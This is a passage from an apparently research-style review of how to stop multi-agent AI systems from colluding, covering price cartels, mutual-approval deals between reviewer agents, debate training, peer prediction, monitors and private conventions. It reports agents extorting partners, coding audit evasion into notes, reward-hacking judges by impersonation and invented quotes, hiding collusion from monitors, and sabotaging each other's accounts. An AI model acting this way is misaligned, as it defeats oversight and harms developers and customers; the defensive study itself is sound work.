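The resulting learning-aware agents learned to extort partners that learned in the ordinary way. They cooperated just enough that the partner did best by cooperating, while they kept the larger share. When two extorters trained further against each other, they learned to cooperate. Groups that mixed learning-aware and ordinary agents also learned to cooperate, but groups of only learning-aware agents kept defecting against each other. These agents kept defecting because they could no longer watch anyone learn, and so had no evidence that their behaviour would change a partner's.

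In a two-player version of Cleanup, the learning-aware agents got ordinary learners to do more of the cleaning. The ordinary learners were exploited, but they still earned more than they did with partners trained by the other methods tested. Exploitation doesn't always leave the other agent better off. In *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (2022), an agent called M-FOS averaged −0.73 per round against a LOLA agent, which averaged −2.09. Two M-FOS agents averaged about −1 each when they played each other. A developer whose agents deal with other people's agents should check how the gains are divided as well as how often the agents cooperate.

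### When reciprocity supports a cartel

Tit-for-tat works much like the punishments that kept prices high among the sellers Calvano and colleagues studied. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) objects more generally that cooperation often depends on punishment, and that agents good at cooperating may undermine competition that benefits others.

The review game shows how serious this can be. Suppose two agents review each other's work, and each gains 10 when the other accepts its item. A reviewer loses 3 by checking an item and an average of 5 in audit penalties by accepting it unchecked, as it did when *qP* was 12.5.

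| What the agents do | Agents' rewards | Developer's value for both items |
|---|---|---|
| Both check | 3 and 3 | 6 |
| One checks, the other accepts blindly | 7 and 1 | 1 |
| Both accept blindly | 5 and 5 | −4 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the developer wants both agents to defect, which here means checking each other's work. An agent earns 2 more by checking, whatever its partner does. But both earn more when neither checks than when both do, and tit-for-tat can sustain mutual approval without checking if the discount factor is at least 1/2. The greedy behaviour that Piche and colleagues wanted to prevent would lead these reviewers to check, while learning-aware training could teach them to approve each other's bad work.

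The formula for Advantage Alignment contains only the agents' own rewards, so nothing in it distinguishes this game from one in which cooperation is good for everyone. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) gives a version for larger groups, which adds a term for every other agent. Counting the developer as one of those agents would not reliably protect it, because if audit penalties had made an agent's recent rounds go badly, training would reinforce actions that harm the developer. The developer's interests need a weight that stays positive whatever has happened to the agent.

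No published experiment seems to have tested this kind of training in a pricing game, but Tran and Yu came close. They trained their small model against a scripted seller that always copied the model's last price. In all three runs, the model learned to keep its price at about the monopoly level. It never punished price cuts itself, and had learned only that its own cuts were unprofitable. The selfish agents that Piche and colleagues trained against reciprocating partners also learned to cooperate. In a market, learning the same thing could lead an ordinary profit-seeking seller to join a cartel.

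The model learned to match its scripted rival's price cuts. When it later faced a copy of itself, the pair's profits were 96 per cent of the way from the competitive to the monopoly level. In four of nine runs, a seller that cut its price by 10 per cent against such a copy lost money by doing so. However, the model never learned to start the price war that would have deterred the undercutting rival, because it rarely tried one. These results, from a very small model with simple rivals, support the objection but do not show how often learning-aware training would produce a cartel.

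Sellers can also cooperate selectively. *Learning to Collude in a Pricing Duopoly* describes an algorithm designed to collude with a copy of itself but price competitively against an ordinary rival. An agent's competitive pricing against ordinary rivals is therefore weak evidence that it won't collude with copies of itself.

Preventing retaliation directly is another option. Sivachandran and Paleja (2026), in *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games*, penalise an agent if its behaviour depends on whether its rival defected in the previous round:

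Rⱼ′ = Rⱼ − λ × ½ Σₐ |πⱼ(a | rival defected) − πⱼ(a | rival cooperated)|

λ sets the size of the penalty. For example, a seller might charge a high price 90 per cent of the time after its rival does, but only 20 per cent of the time after its rival cuts its price. That seller loses 0.7λ even if the rival never cuts its price, because the penalty applies to the threat. Sivachandran and Paleja prove that, under their assumptions, a large enough λ eliminates stable outcomes that depend on punishment. They also report that the method substantially reduced collusion among learning algorithms that set prices or quantities.

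But the penalty may also affect honest competition, because a seller's price can depend on what its rival did even when the seller isn't punishing anyone. Tran and Yu calculate that, in their market, a seller that maximises its current profit responds to a rival's price cut with a cut 29 to 44 per cent as large.

The penalty also can't prevent high prices that don't depend on retaliation. In *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents*, Arslan, Kim and Xiao (2026) randomly assigned simulated sellers either to keep the same rival throughout training or to switch rivals after every episode. Keeping the same rival raised profits by 27 per cent of the gap between competitive and monopoly profits. Prices rose even when sellers couldn't see each other's prices, so they couldn't punish a rival for cutting its price.

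Arslan and colleagues suggest that sellers who keep meeting learn from the same sequence of prices. When one tries a high price and both earn well, each learns to value the price it was charging. Only about half of this explanation's predictions held up, so the cause remains uncertain. Switching partners during training may still be a useful precaution, but it would also make it harder for learning-aware agents to teach a partner to cooperate.

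The developer may want two agents on a team to reciprocate in some ways, such as exchanging useful notes, but not by trading approvals. The penalty could therefore apply only to their verdicts, so that a reviewer loses reward if its chance of accepting an item depends on how that item's producer treated the reviewer's own work. In the mutual-review example, neither agent could then use its verdicts to reward the other for blind acceptance, and each would earn 2 more by checking.

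## Rewarding agents for catching each other's errors

Two agents have a reason to strike a deal only if it raises their combined reward. A developer can rule this out by making one agent's gain the other's loss:

R₁ + R₂ = constant

Whatever the agents then do, including transferring reward to each other, one can gain only if the other loses, unless effort also lowers their rewards. In that case, two evenly matched opponents could both gain if they stopped trying, since each would still win half the time.

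Strictly opposed rewards can also make a reviewer useless. Suppose the producer in the review game earns 10 per accepted item and the reviewer loses 10. The reviewer then loses 10 per item if it accepts everything, 6 + 3 = 9 if it checks, and nothing if it rejects everything. It therefore rejects everything, including good work, and the developer gets 0. The reviewer's reward has to depend on whether its verdicts are right.

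### Fees for confirmed faults

Suppose the reviewer instead earns F for each bad item it rejects, once the developer confirms the fault, and loses L for each good item it rejects. It earns nothing for accepting items, and the producer still earns 10 for each item accepted.

| Reviewer's conduct | Reviewer alone | Both agents, if the developer pays the fee | Both agents, if the producer pays the fee |
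|---|---|---|---|
| Check, reject only bad items | 0.4F − 3 | 3 + 0.4F | 3 |
| Accept everything | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Reject everything | 0.4F − 0.6L | 0.4F − 0.6L | −0.6L |

A lone reviewer prefers checking items to accepting them all if F is at least 7.5, and to rejecting them all if L is at least 5. Without L, it could collect every fee by rejecting all the items without checking them.

If the agents can bargain, they compare their combined rewards and choose checking only if 3 + 0.4F ≥ 10, or F ≥ 17.5. The threshold is the same as for audit penalties because the pair gains as much from earning a fee for rejecting a bad item as from avoiding an equal penalty for accepting it.

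Making the producer pay the fee also gives the producer a reason to take care. But the fee then cancels out of the joint total, which is 3 for checking and 10 for accepting everything, so no fee is high enough to prevent collusion, and a higher fee just leads to a higher bribe. With a fee of 100, for example, checking leaves the producer with 6 − 40 = −34 and the reviewer with 40 − 3 = 37. If the producer instead pays the reviewer 40 per item to accept everything, the producer gets −30 and the reviewer gets 40, so both are better off.

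A fee from the developer has a different weakness. Suppose the producer can make an item bad on purpose and tell the reviewer, which then rejects it without checking and collects the fee, F. If F is above 10, the pair earns more this way than by accepting everything. If F is 17.5, the pair earns 17.5 per sabotaged item but only 10 per honestly checked one. So if the agents can bargain with each other and sabotage items, no fee works by itself.

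Combining a small fee with audits can solve this. If the reviewer also faces an expected penalty of *qP* for each bad item it accepts, the pair prefers checking to accepting everything when F + *qP* ≥ 17.5, and to planting faults when F ≤ 5. With F = 4 and *qP* = 14, the pair earns 4.6 by checking, 4.4 by accepting everything and 4 by planting faults.

Confirming a fault is often easier than auditing an accepted item, because the reviewer can point to the problem. But the developer must also inspect rejected items to find the good ones. If it inspects one rejection in ten, L has to be 50 instead of 5. Fees also have to rise as the producer improves. If only 5 per cent of items are bad, a lone reviewer won't check items unless the fee is at least 60. The developer can avoid the higher fee by mixing in items it knows are bad, and it doesn't have to confirm those faults.

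### Opposed rewards in a simulated market

*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Market Making* (Wang, Ventre and Polukarov, 2025) compared self-interested, competitive and hybrid agents. Market makers offer both to buy and to sell an asset, and they earn the spread, which is the gap between the two prices. In the simulation, the asset's underlying price moved randomly, and market makers that quoted closer to it received more of the customers' orders.

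Wang and colleagues first trained a self-interested agent, A, and froze it. They then trained three other agents against it. B1's reward was its own profit, less a penalty for holding a large position. B2's reward was −r_A, the exact opposite of A's. The hybrid, B*, chose a weight ω between 0 and 1 as part of each action and received

ω r_self − (1 − ω) r_A − c(ω − 0.5)²

where r_self is its own risk-adjusted profit and c sets a penalty for extreme weights. The table gives the results from pairing the trained agents. When B2 faced B1, it had B1's profit as its target instead of A's.

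| Pair | Mean profits | Share of trades (%) | Average spread | Steps in which both had a negative reward (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B1 | 193 and 275 | 37 and 63 | 4.62 | 10.4 |
| A and B2 | 81 and 261 | 16 and 84 | 4.01 | 15.3 |
| A and B* | 172 and 285 | 33 and 67 | 4.63 | 10.7 |
| B1 and B1 | 219 and 223 | 50 and 50 | 4.24 | 12.1 |
| B1 and B2 | 105 and 234 | 24 and 76 | 3.65 | 14.9 |
| B1 and B* | 215 and 219 | 47 and 53 | 4.28 | 11.5 |

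B2 hurt its rivals and helped customers, who paid the narrowest spreads when it was in the market. But the agents could only set quotes, so B2 could hurt a rival only by offering customers a better price. Agents with more options might sabotage their rivals, like the copies of Claude that disabled each other's accounts.

The hybrid was less aggressive, and spreads were about as wide as with B1. Its average ω was about 0.70 against both opponents. The reward formula offers a simpler explanation for this than Wang and colleagues' reading, which is that the hybrid adapts to self-interested rivals. Raising ω increases B*'s reward whenever r_self + r_A is positive, so if both agents usually make money, B* should favour its own profit until the penalty stops it. A developer who lets an agent choose the weights in its own objective should expect it to choose the ones that give it the highest reward.

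To look for coordination, Wang and colleagues measured how far apart the agents' quotes were, how much their positions diverged, how often they filled orders on the same side at once, and how often their quotes nearly matched. They found no evidence of collusion between A and B1, and suggested this was because the agents couldn't influence the underlying price. But the agents did control the spread, which is what customers pay. The more important reasons were probably that the agents couldn't see each other's quotes and that A was frozen while the others learned, so no two agents could learn an arrangement together.

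Two copies of B1 had nearly matching quotes in 47 per cent of steps, compared with zero for every other pair. Identical policies facing similar conditions will often quote alike, so this isn't good evidence of collusion either. Still, the spread with two copies was 4.24, no narrower than the 4.19 that one copy charged when it was alone. The study doesn't report what the spread would have been under full competition or full collusion, so we can't tell how close any pair came to either.

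### Adversaries that refuse to do the task

Adversarial training sets an agent against an opponent that is rewarded when the agent fails. The opponent looks for weaknesses, and the agent learns to fix them. This works well in games such as chess, where one side's loss is the other's win. But in a task that needs two agents, the opponent can make the agent fail by refusing to help. Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, call this self-sabotage, because the opponent also acts against its own interest in the original task.

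In their example, one agent chooses A or B, and its partner chooses C, D or E. C and D each suit one of the first agent's choices, while E gives −1 whatever the first agent does. An adversarial partner always picks E, which teaches the first agent nothing because A and B then score the same.

Their remedy allows only rational opponents, meaning ones whose policy is the best reply to at least one policy the agent might have. This rules out E but allows C and D. The opponent can then exploit an agent that always picks A, so the agent learns to mix A and B equally, which guarantees it an average of 0.5 against any rational opponent.

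Rational policy gradient enforces this rule by giving the opponent a practice partner, called a manipulator:

Opponent: maximise its own reward in the task when it plays with the manipulator

Manipulator: maximise the harm the opponent does to the agent under test

The manipulator steers the opponent by choosing what it practises against, using the same kind of calculation as LOLA. The opponent never trains to do harm. The developer discards the manipulator after training.

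Lauffer and colleagues tested this in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare dishes together. They trained pairs of policies to do well with copies of themselves and badly with each other, a method meant to produce different cooking styles. Without the rationality rule, policies scored 240 with copies of themselves but 1.25 with each other, because they blocked their partner from reaching the plate dispenser. With the rule, they scored 240 in both pairings, which suggests that this kitchen had little room for different styles.

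The method also found a real weakness in a cook that had trained only with itself. That cook expected its partner to move clockwise around the kitchen. The score fell from 240 to 4.6 when the partner moved anticlockwise, which is a sensible way to cook.

In the review game, the rule would exclude a reviewer that rejects everything, because rejection is never the best reply when both agents earn the recorded score. But because the rule defines rationality by the agents' own rewards, it would still allow blind acceptance, which is always a best reply under that score. Rational policy gradient can therefore keep an adversary from wrecking the task, but the developer still needs a score that rewards honest reviewing. The method also requires a lot of computation, and Lauffer and colleagues tested it only in small games.

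### Debate before a judge

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes giving two agents opposed rewards on questions that a human can't easily answer directly. The agents take turns making short statements, and a human decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. An agent that stays quiet about its opponent's mistake gives up a chance to win, so neither has a reason to cover for the other. The hope is that the judge will find a false claim easier to recognise once an equally capable opponent has attacked it.

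But the agents' reward depends on the judge's decision, so training rewards whatever persuades the judge. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported the first clear gain in judges' accuracy from training debaters. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues tested whether debate still works when training continues for much longer.

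The researchers used mathematics problems, with one model playing two roles. Alice wrote a solution, Bob criticised it, and a weaker model that didn't learn during training judged whether Alice's answer was correct. The judge voted eight times, and Alice's reward was the share of votes in her favour, *r*. Bob's reward was 1 − *r*. In the comparison runs, the judge saw only Alice's solution. The researchers knew the right answers but used them only to measure accuracy.

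Without Bob, Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy fell. She learned to write comments that impersonated the judge or a critic, and about 90 per cent of her solutions contained them by 30 per cent of the way through training. With Bob, she didn't develop these tricks, and her accuracy stayed near its peak. Accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent with debate and 72.6 per cent without, compared with 77.3 per cent for a model trained on the right answers, so debate closed about 45 per cent of the gap. The two-point gain is small, but avoiding the later decline is valuable because a developer who doesn't know the right answers can't tell when to stop training.

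However, Bob often tried to win without finding errors. In early runs without a word limit, he wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long arguments. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this, but also left him less room to explain a subtle error. Even with a limit, he quibbled over the wording of problems and by the end rarely conceded that a solution was right, although his usual prompt told him to confirm correct ones. When the researchers weakened the judge, he invented quotations from Alice's work. Letting Alice reply partly made up for the weaker judge. Kenton and colleagues think that current debate training will lead players to manipulate the judge unless developers restrict them.

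Opposed rewards weren't enough when neither side criticized the other's work. Kenton and colleagues also showed the judge two separate solutions and rewarded only the one it preferred. The model learned to exploit the judge faster than when the judge saw one solution at a time, perhaps because competing to look better didn't help expose mistakes.

One of their tests, which used the weakened judge, comes close to ordering two agents to collude. They told Alice to give wrong answers and told Bob to mislead the judge, including by defending those answers. Training still raised Alice's accuracy to about the same peak as without these instructions, although the judge's verdicts were less reliable. This is encouraging, but agents may give up an instruction in a prompt more easily than a habit that earlier training has rewarded.

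Debate also depends on how good the critic and the judge are. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested it on code and logic problems without training the debaters. It helped only when the critic was better at recognising correct answers than the judge alone. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, found that reading a debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent on questions about unfamiliar technologies. The judges chose between two answers, so this was only moderately better than guessing. A single adviser, who might be arguing for either answer, did not improve their accuracy. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 rose from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, a drop that could be due to chance.

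Developers can also reward a model for making its work easier to check. In a prover-verifier game, one model learns to write solutions that a weaker model can verify. This can make the solutions less accurate, a loss called the legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) uses one model to solve the problem and another to translate the solution into a form that the verifier can check. The tests used simple mathematics and small models.

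Easier checking helps much more against laziness than against bribery. If notes reduce the effort of a check from 3 to 1 and take the producer 1 unit of effort to write, the fee needed to make a reviewer acting alone check falls from 7.5 to 2.5. The fee needed to prevent a bargain falls only from 17.5 to 15, because the agents can still divide the gain from extra acceptances.

### Agreement with a second reviewer

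A second reviewer can replace some of the developer's own inspections. Suppose the second reviewer honestly checks each item, and the first earns M whenever their verdicts match. The first reviewer earns M − 3 by checking, 0.6M by accepting everything and 0.4M by rejecting everything, so it checks if M is at least 7.5, or at least 17.5 if the producer can bribe it. A fault fee has the same thresholds but requires the developer to confirm faults.

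The second reviewer also needs a reason to be honest. Suppose both reviewers earn M for matching. If both accept everything, each gets M without any effort, while if both check honestly, each is left with M − 3. The reward for agreement therefore leads both to accept everything without checking.

Peer prediction methods address this by rewarding only agreement that carries information. One simple version subtracts how often the reviewers' verdicts match on different items:

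Score = (matches on the same item) − (matches on different items)

Two reviewers that accept everything always match, both on the same item and on different items, so they score 1 − 1 = 0. Two honest reviewers always match on the same item and match on different items with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52, so they score 1 − 0.52 = 0.48. If the second reviewer is honest, the first should check when 0.48M is at least 3, which means when M is at least 6.25.

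But the reviewers can still agree on something irrelevant. If both accept items with an even number of words and reject the rest, their verdicts on the same item always match, and their verdicts on different items match about half the time. They score 0.5, more than honest reviewers, without checking anything. Copies of the same model might settle on a cue like this without exchanging messages.

*Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (2025) uses a more sophisticated measure based on a determinant. With two possible verdicts, it is

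P(both accept) × P(both reject) − P(only first accepts) × P(only second accepts)

Blind acceptance again scores 0, and honest checking scores 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The paper proves that if an agent's peer reports truthfully, the agent can't do better than reporting truthfully too, although consistently swapping "accept" and "reject" would earn just as much. The proof compares truthful reports only with distorted versions of the same information, so it doesn't rule out both reviewers switching to another cue. The word-count rule, for example, would score 0.25, more than honest checking.

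*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) used peer prediction to evaluate and train language models without a stronger judge. Its theorems cover only an agent deceiving alone, and it leaves collusion among participants as an open problem. Reviewers from different developers that cannot communicate are therefore a better choice than two copies of one model. The developer training the agents should also inspect some items itself to check that agreement between reviewers still indicates quality.

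### Rewards for reporting a deal

Competition authorities often break up cartels by offering leniency to the first member that confesses. Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, give the example of a European truck cartel, which the manufacturer MAN revealed, avoiding a fine of about €1.2 billion. They suggest a similar scheme for AI agents, in which the first agent to abandon a collusive pattern and hand over its logs would escape punishment and keep or increase its reward, while agents that confessed later would receive less. Other agents could receive bounties for reports that an overseer confirms, and some could be assigned only to watch for collusion.

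The review game shows how large such a reward might need to be. When *qP* was 12.5, the bribe for blind acceptance gave the pair 2 more per item than checking. With a discount factor of 0.9, the deal is worth 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20 to them. Suppose reporting ends the deal and the first agent to report it gets a reward W. If only the reviewer can report, the producer can offer it nearly all 20 to stay quiet, so W has to exceed 20. If both can report, W only has to exceed 10, because no split can give both agents more than 10.

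But two agents could also make deals just to report them, taking turns to collect W. The developer can prevent this by penalizing the reported agent at least as much as it rewards the one that reports. If the two amounts are equal, though, they cancel out in the agents' combined reward, just as a fee from the producer would. Agents that can bind each other to silence then lose nothing by doing so. Leniency therefore works best when the agents can't make binding promises.

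Idowu and colleagues also describe a proposal by Banerjee (2023) for pricing agents. The first seller to cut a collusive price would have its revenue guaranteed, but only if its rivals then tried to punish it by cutting theirs. Each seller could therefore undercut the others without fearing a price war. If the threat works, prices fall immediately and nobody has to pay out the guarantee.

Rewarding agents for reporting each other can fail in several ways. Agents may file false reports against competitors, and an overseer may struggle to verify a claim about what another agent has learned. An agent may also take part in collusion without representing it as collusion, and so have nothing to confess. Colluders may retaliate against an agent that reports them, and a developer can erase an agent's record by resetting or copying the agent.

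Idowu and colleagues did not test any of this on agents, and describe their work as mainly conceptual. The experiment they present used punishment instead of leniency. Simulated platforms colluded less when they lost reward for charging more than the market average, and hardly at all when the penalty was large. Some agents at Google DeepMind have blown the whistle spontaneously, but that doesn't show what agents would do if they were trained with a reward for reporting. A useful experiment would offer the reward both to honest pairs of agents and to pairs that have already learned to collude, then count the collusive deals it ends and the false reports it produces.

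## Keeping a shared reward and adding constraints

A shared reward encourages agents to divide up work and help each other. Separating their rewards or setting the agents against each other weakens that incentive. A developer can instead keep the shared reward and subtract a penalty for harm the group does, make collusion harder to coordinate, or change which agents train together.

### Counting harm to outsiders

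A reward based only on the group's success ignores everyone else, so the most direct correction is to subtract the harm done to them:

R = G − *w*Ĥ

Here G is the recorded score minus the agents' effort, Ĥ is the developer's estimate of the harm, and *w* is the weight on that estimate.

In the review game, suppose each bad item the reviewer accepts does 30 units of harm that the recorded score leaves out. Accepting everything then does 0.4 × 30 = 12 units of harm per item on average. If the developer measures all of this harm and sets *w* to 1, accepting everything earns 10 − 12 = −2, while checking earns 6 − 3 = 3. These rewards match the developer's own values for the two choices, because the grader records 10 points for an accepted bad item that is worth −20 to the developer, a gap of 30.

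If the developer measures only half the harm, accepting everything earns 10 − 6 = 4, which again beats checking. Checking earns more only if *w* times the measured share of the harm is at least 7/12, or about 0.58.

A developer that suspects it is missing some harm can raise the weight, but only up to a point. Suppose a check misses one bad item in ten. Checking then earns 3.4 and does 1.2 units of harm per item. If the developer measures all the harm, any weight above about 2.8 makes rejecting everything, including good work, the best choice for the agents. A weight of 2.5 would lead the agents to check items whether the developer measured all the harm or only a quarter of it.

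Raising the weight doesn't help if some kinds of harm go entirely unmeasured. Suppose half the bad items crash, which the developer notices, and the other half contain security flaws, which the developer misses. A quick test that takes 1 unit of effort finds the crashes. A reviewer that runs only this test and accepts everything that passes earns 0.8 × 10 − 1 = 7, whatever the weight, because none of the remaining harm appears in Ĥ. The developer gets 7 − 0.2 × 30 = 1 per item instead of 3.

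Random inspections can fix this if the inspectors can recognise both kinds of fault. Suppose the developer inspects one accepted item in ten and penalises the agents 300 for each bad one found. The average penalty per bad item, *qP*, is then 30, which equals the true harm and is well above the audit threshold of 17.5. Inspections can't catch harm that appears only later or where the inspectors don't look.

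Incomplete measurement does less damage when agents can adjust their behaviour gradually. In the earlier market, two pricing agents that shared the sellers' joint profit charged 6 for a product that cost 2 to make. If the developer adds the customers' surplus to their reward with weight *w*, the best price becomes

*P* = (12 − 10*w*)/(2 − *w*)

Giving the customers' surplus full weight lowers the price to 2, while half weight lowers it to about 4.67, which removes a third of the overcharge. In the review game, by contrast, measuring half the harm changes nothing.

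### Capping the harm

A developer may find it easier to say how much harm it will tolerate than to choose a weight. It can then have the agents maximise G while keeping average measured harm below a cap, B. A standard way to do this replaces the fixed weight with a multiplier, λ, that changes during training:

Agents' reward = G − λ(Ĥ − B)

λ ← max(0, λ + η(Ĥ − B))

where η sets how quickly λ changes. The multiplier rises while harm is above the cap and falls while it is below.

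Suppose the cap is 3 units of harm per item. If the reviewer checks with probability *c*, harm is 12(1 − *c*), so it must check at least 75 per cent of items. The multiplier should move towards 7/12, where checking and blind acceptance score the same. The developer doesn't need to know that number in advance. At a checking rate of 75 per cent, the developer's value, 5*c* − 2, is 1.75 per item.

If only half the harm is measured, the reviewer can meet the same cap by checking half the items. True harm is then 6, twice the cap, and the developer's value is 0.5. This is still better than the −2 the developer would get with a fixed weight of 1, which would lead the reviewer to stop checking.

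But once agents meet a cap, they have no reason to reduce harm any further. A cap on average harm may also permit an occasional disaster. Training may not settle smoothly either, because the agents earn the most by never checking if λ is just below 7/12 and by always checking if it is just above, so their behaviour can swing back and forth around the cap.

### Penalising coordination

The developer can try to make collusion harder to organise instead of measuring harm. Idowu and colleagues suggest limiting messages to what the task requires and having agents act without seeing each other's current moves, as in a sealed-bid auction. Agents could also receive only delayed totals of what others did, which would make it harder to tell whether a partner had kept a bargain.

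These limits could stop deals like the ones some of Shi, Zhang and Yang's agents negotiated openly in chat. But agents can also coordinate through the timing or order of their actions, and in the review game the reviewer can accept everything unchecked without any messages. A complete ban would also prevent a producer from sending notes or marking its bad items, which could otherwise raise the developer's value from 3 to as much as 6.

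Tight message limits may even encourage collusion. Shi, Zhang and Yang's agents had no room to send the logs needed to accept work honestly, and Cahyono's colluding pairs accepted very little faulty work once they could send complete logs. A form with fixed fields for test results and files would probably work better than a short message limit, because agents could send evidence without having much room to bargain.

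Another approach penalises agents when their actions depend on each other. The usual measure is mutual information, which is zero if two things are independent:

I(X; Y) = Σ P(*x*, *y*) log₂ [P(*x*, *y*) / (P(*x*)P(*y*))]

The developer could subtract a multiple of this from the shared reward, but the result depends heavily on what X and Y are. An honest reviewer's verdict should depend on what the producer submits, and once the item's quality is known, the producer's identity should make no difference. The table compares the two measures when half the items come from the reviewer's usual partner and all producers' items are equally good on average.

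| Reviewer's conduct | Dependence of verdict on quality (bits) | Dependence of verdict on producer, for items of equal quality (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Checks everyone's items | 0.97 | 0 |
| Accepts everyone's items unchecked | 0 | 0 |
| Checks strangers' items, accepts its partner's unchecked | 0.32 | 0.40 |

Penalising the reviewer when its decisions depend on who produced an item targets favouritism without discouraging honest checking. Penalising dependence on the item's quality would push the reviewer towards blind acceptance. The developer still has to know the quality of at least a sample of items, and a reviewer that is equally careless with every producer receives no penalty.

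The developer can also fine agents when a monitor flags their behaviour. Suppose a monitor flags 80 per cent of blind acceptances, but also mistakenly flags 10 per cent of the cases in which a producer's notes helped the reviewer check an item. It never flags checks done without notes. If each flag costs the pair κ, their combined rewards per item are

Accept everything: 10 − 0.8κ

Check with notes: 4 − 0.1κ

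Check without notes: 3

A fine between about 8.6 and 10 deters blind acceptance and still leaves the notes worth using. If the monitor catches only half of blind acceptances, the fine has to be at least 14 to deter them. With a fine that high, the risk of a false alarm outweighs the benefit of the notes, so the agents stop using them. A less accurate monitor can therefore lead agents to give up useful teamwork even if the fine is high enough to stop collusion.

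Idowu and colleagues warn about this kind of over-deterrence. They also point out that copies of the same model may behave alike without coordinating, because they share training data, so a monitor that looks for similar behaviour may raise many false alarms.

Under a shared reward, a fine penalizes the whole team, so it discourages agents from reporting each other unless the developer exempts incidents that the team reports itself. Training against a monitor can also teach agents to hide collusion instead of stopping it, a risk that Idowu and colleagues raised in 2026. A separate monitor that plays no part in training is therefore worth keeping.

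### How agents develop private codes

Agents that always train together can develop private conventions, signals that only they understand. Researchers often study these in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. The players try to play cards of each colour in order, for a maximum of 25 points, and can give each other hints about colour or rank. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives the example of hinting "blue" to mean "play the first card from the left". A new partner would misunderstand this hint because nothing in the rules connects it to that action.

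A similar code could help agents get around an audit. Suppose a producer can tell which of its items the developer will inspect, and marks them with a particular phrase in its notes. The reviewer then checks only the marked items and accepts the rest. Someone reading the notes might see nothing wrong.

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, proposed a way to discourage such codes. Ordinary training, called self-play, maximises the score J(π¹, π²) that two policies achieve together. Other-play maximises

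E[J(π¹, φ(π²))]

where φ is a random relabelling that leaves the game itself unchanged. In Hanabi, the two agents see the colours under different labels, which change from game to game. One agent's "blue" may be the other's "red", so a code that depends on a particular colour stops working.

Hu and colleagues illustrate the idea with ten levers. Two strangers each choose a lever, and they get a reward only if they choose the same one. The reward is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. Agents trained together agree on one of the nine and get 1. But when agents trained separately are paired, they usually choose different levers and average about 0.11. Other-play shuffles the nine identical levers, so the agents learn to choose the 0.9 lever, as will anyone who reasons the same way.

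In Hanabi, Hu and colleagues trained 12 agents with each method and tested every agent with its training partner and with the other 11.

| Training method | Score with familiar partner | Score with unfamiliar partners |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play, plus practice at predicting which cards are playable | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Other-play, plus the same practice | 24.06 | 22.07 |

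The self-play agents scored very well with their own partners but very poorly with anyone else. Training with other-play greatly improved scores with unfamiliar partners and barely lowered scores with familiar ones. It also seemed to help agents play with people. Twenty members of a board game club averaged 15.75 points with an other-play agent and 9.15 with a self-play agent.

Some private codes survived. One agent used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", and shuffling the colours doesn't disrupt that. The developer also has to know in advance which parts of the task are interchangeable. This is easy for the colours in Hanabi but much harder for ordinary language, where few words can be swapped without changing the meaning.

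In *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) found a simpler method that doesn't require this knowledge. They gave agents a bonus during training for choosing their actions more randomly, which makes it harder to settle on an arbitrary code. With a large enough bonus, agents given standard training in Hanabi scored nearly the same with unfamiliar partners as with familiar ones, and did better with unfamiliar partners than agents trained with earlier specialised methods. But in another cooperative game, Yokai, making all the agents agree took so much randomness that they played very badly.

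Other-play has worked better in Yokai. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents trained with other-play could work with partners whose developers had implemented it differently. Pairs of unfamiliar agents averaged 4.89 points when they came from the same implementation and 4.85 when they came from different ones. The researchers simulated the different developers by changing details of their own code, and they excluded 11 of the 22 versions because those did poorly even with familiar partners.

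### Training with many partners

The developer can also train an agent with a varied group of partners. With K partner policies, the agent maximises its average score:

(1/K) Σₖ J(π, πₖ)

The partners need to differ in their style of play. Two cooks may walk different routes around a kitchen while both do nothing but carry onions. *PopGen* (Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to describe distinct styles of play and write a program for each. It trained agents with these programs as partners, then tested them with new partners in the cooking game Overcooked. When each agent was paired with the new partner it did worst with, the average reward was 31.2, compared with 11.2 for the best of the other methods and zero for self-play. However, the standard deviation across five training runs was 44.6, so the method was far from reliable.

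Hu and colleagues had tried training with a population of agents in Hanabi, but the trained agents didn't score well with unfamiliar partners. The lever game suggests why. If every partner in the population prefers one of the nine levers that give a reward of 1, an agent trained with them has no reason to choose the one that gives 0.9.

Some methods teach an agent to adapt to its partners' codes instead of avoiding them. *ConventionPlay* (2026) aims to produce agents that can coordinate with any convention in a population. This ability is useful in a teammate but could be dangerous in a reviewer, which might learn to adopt whatever code a producer uses.

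### What language models do with unfamiliar partners

Large populations of partners are expensive to build for language models. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion*, instead trained each agent with an adversary that imitates its partner but changes some of its behaviour to cause trouble. Each agent maximises

min over *p* of [U(*x*, *p*) + (1/τ) KL(*p*, *y*)]

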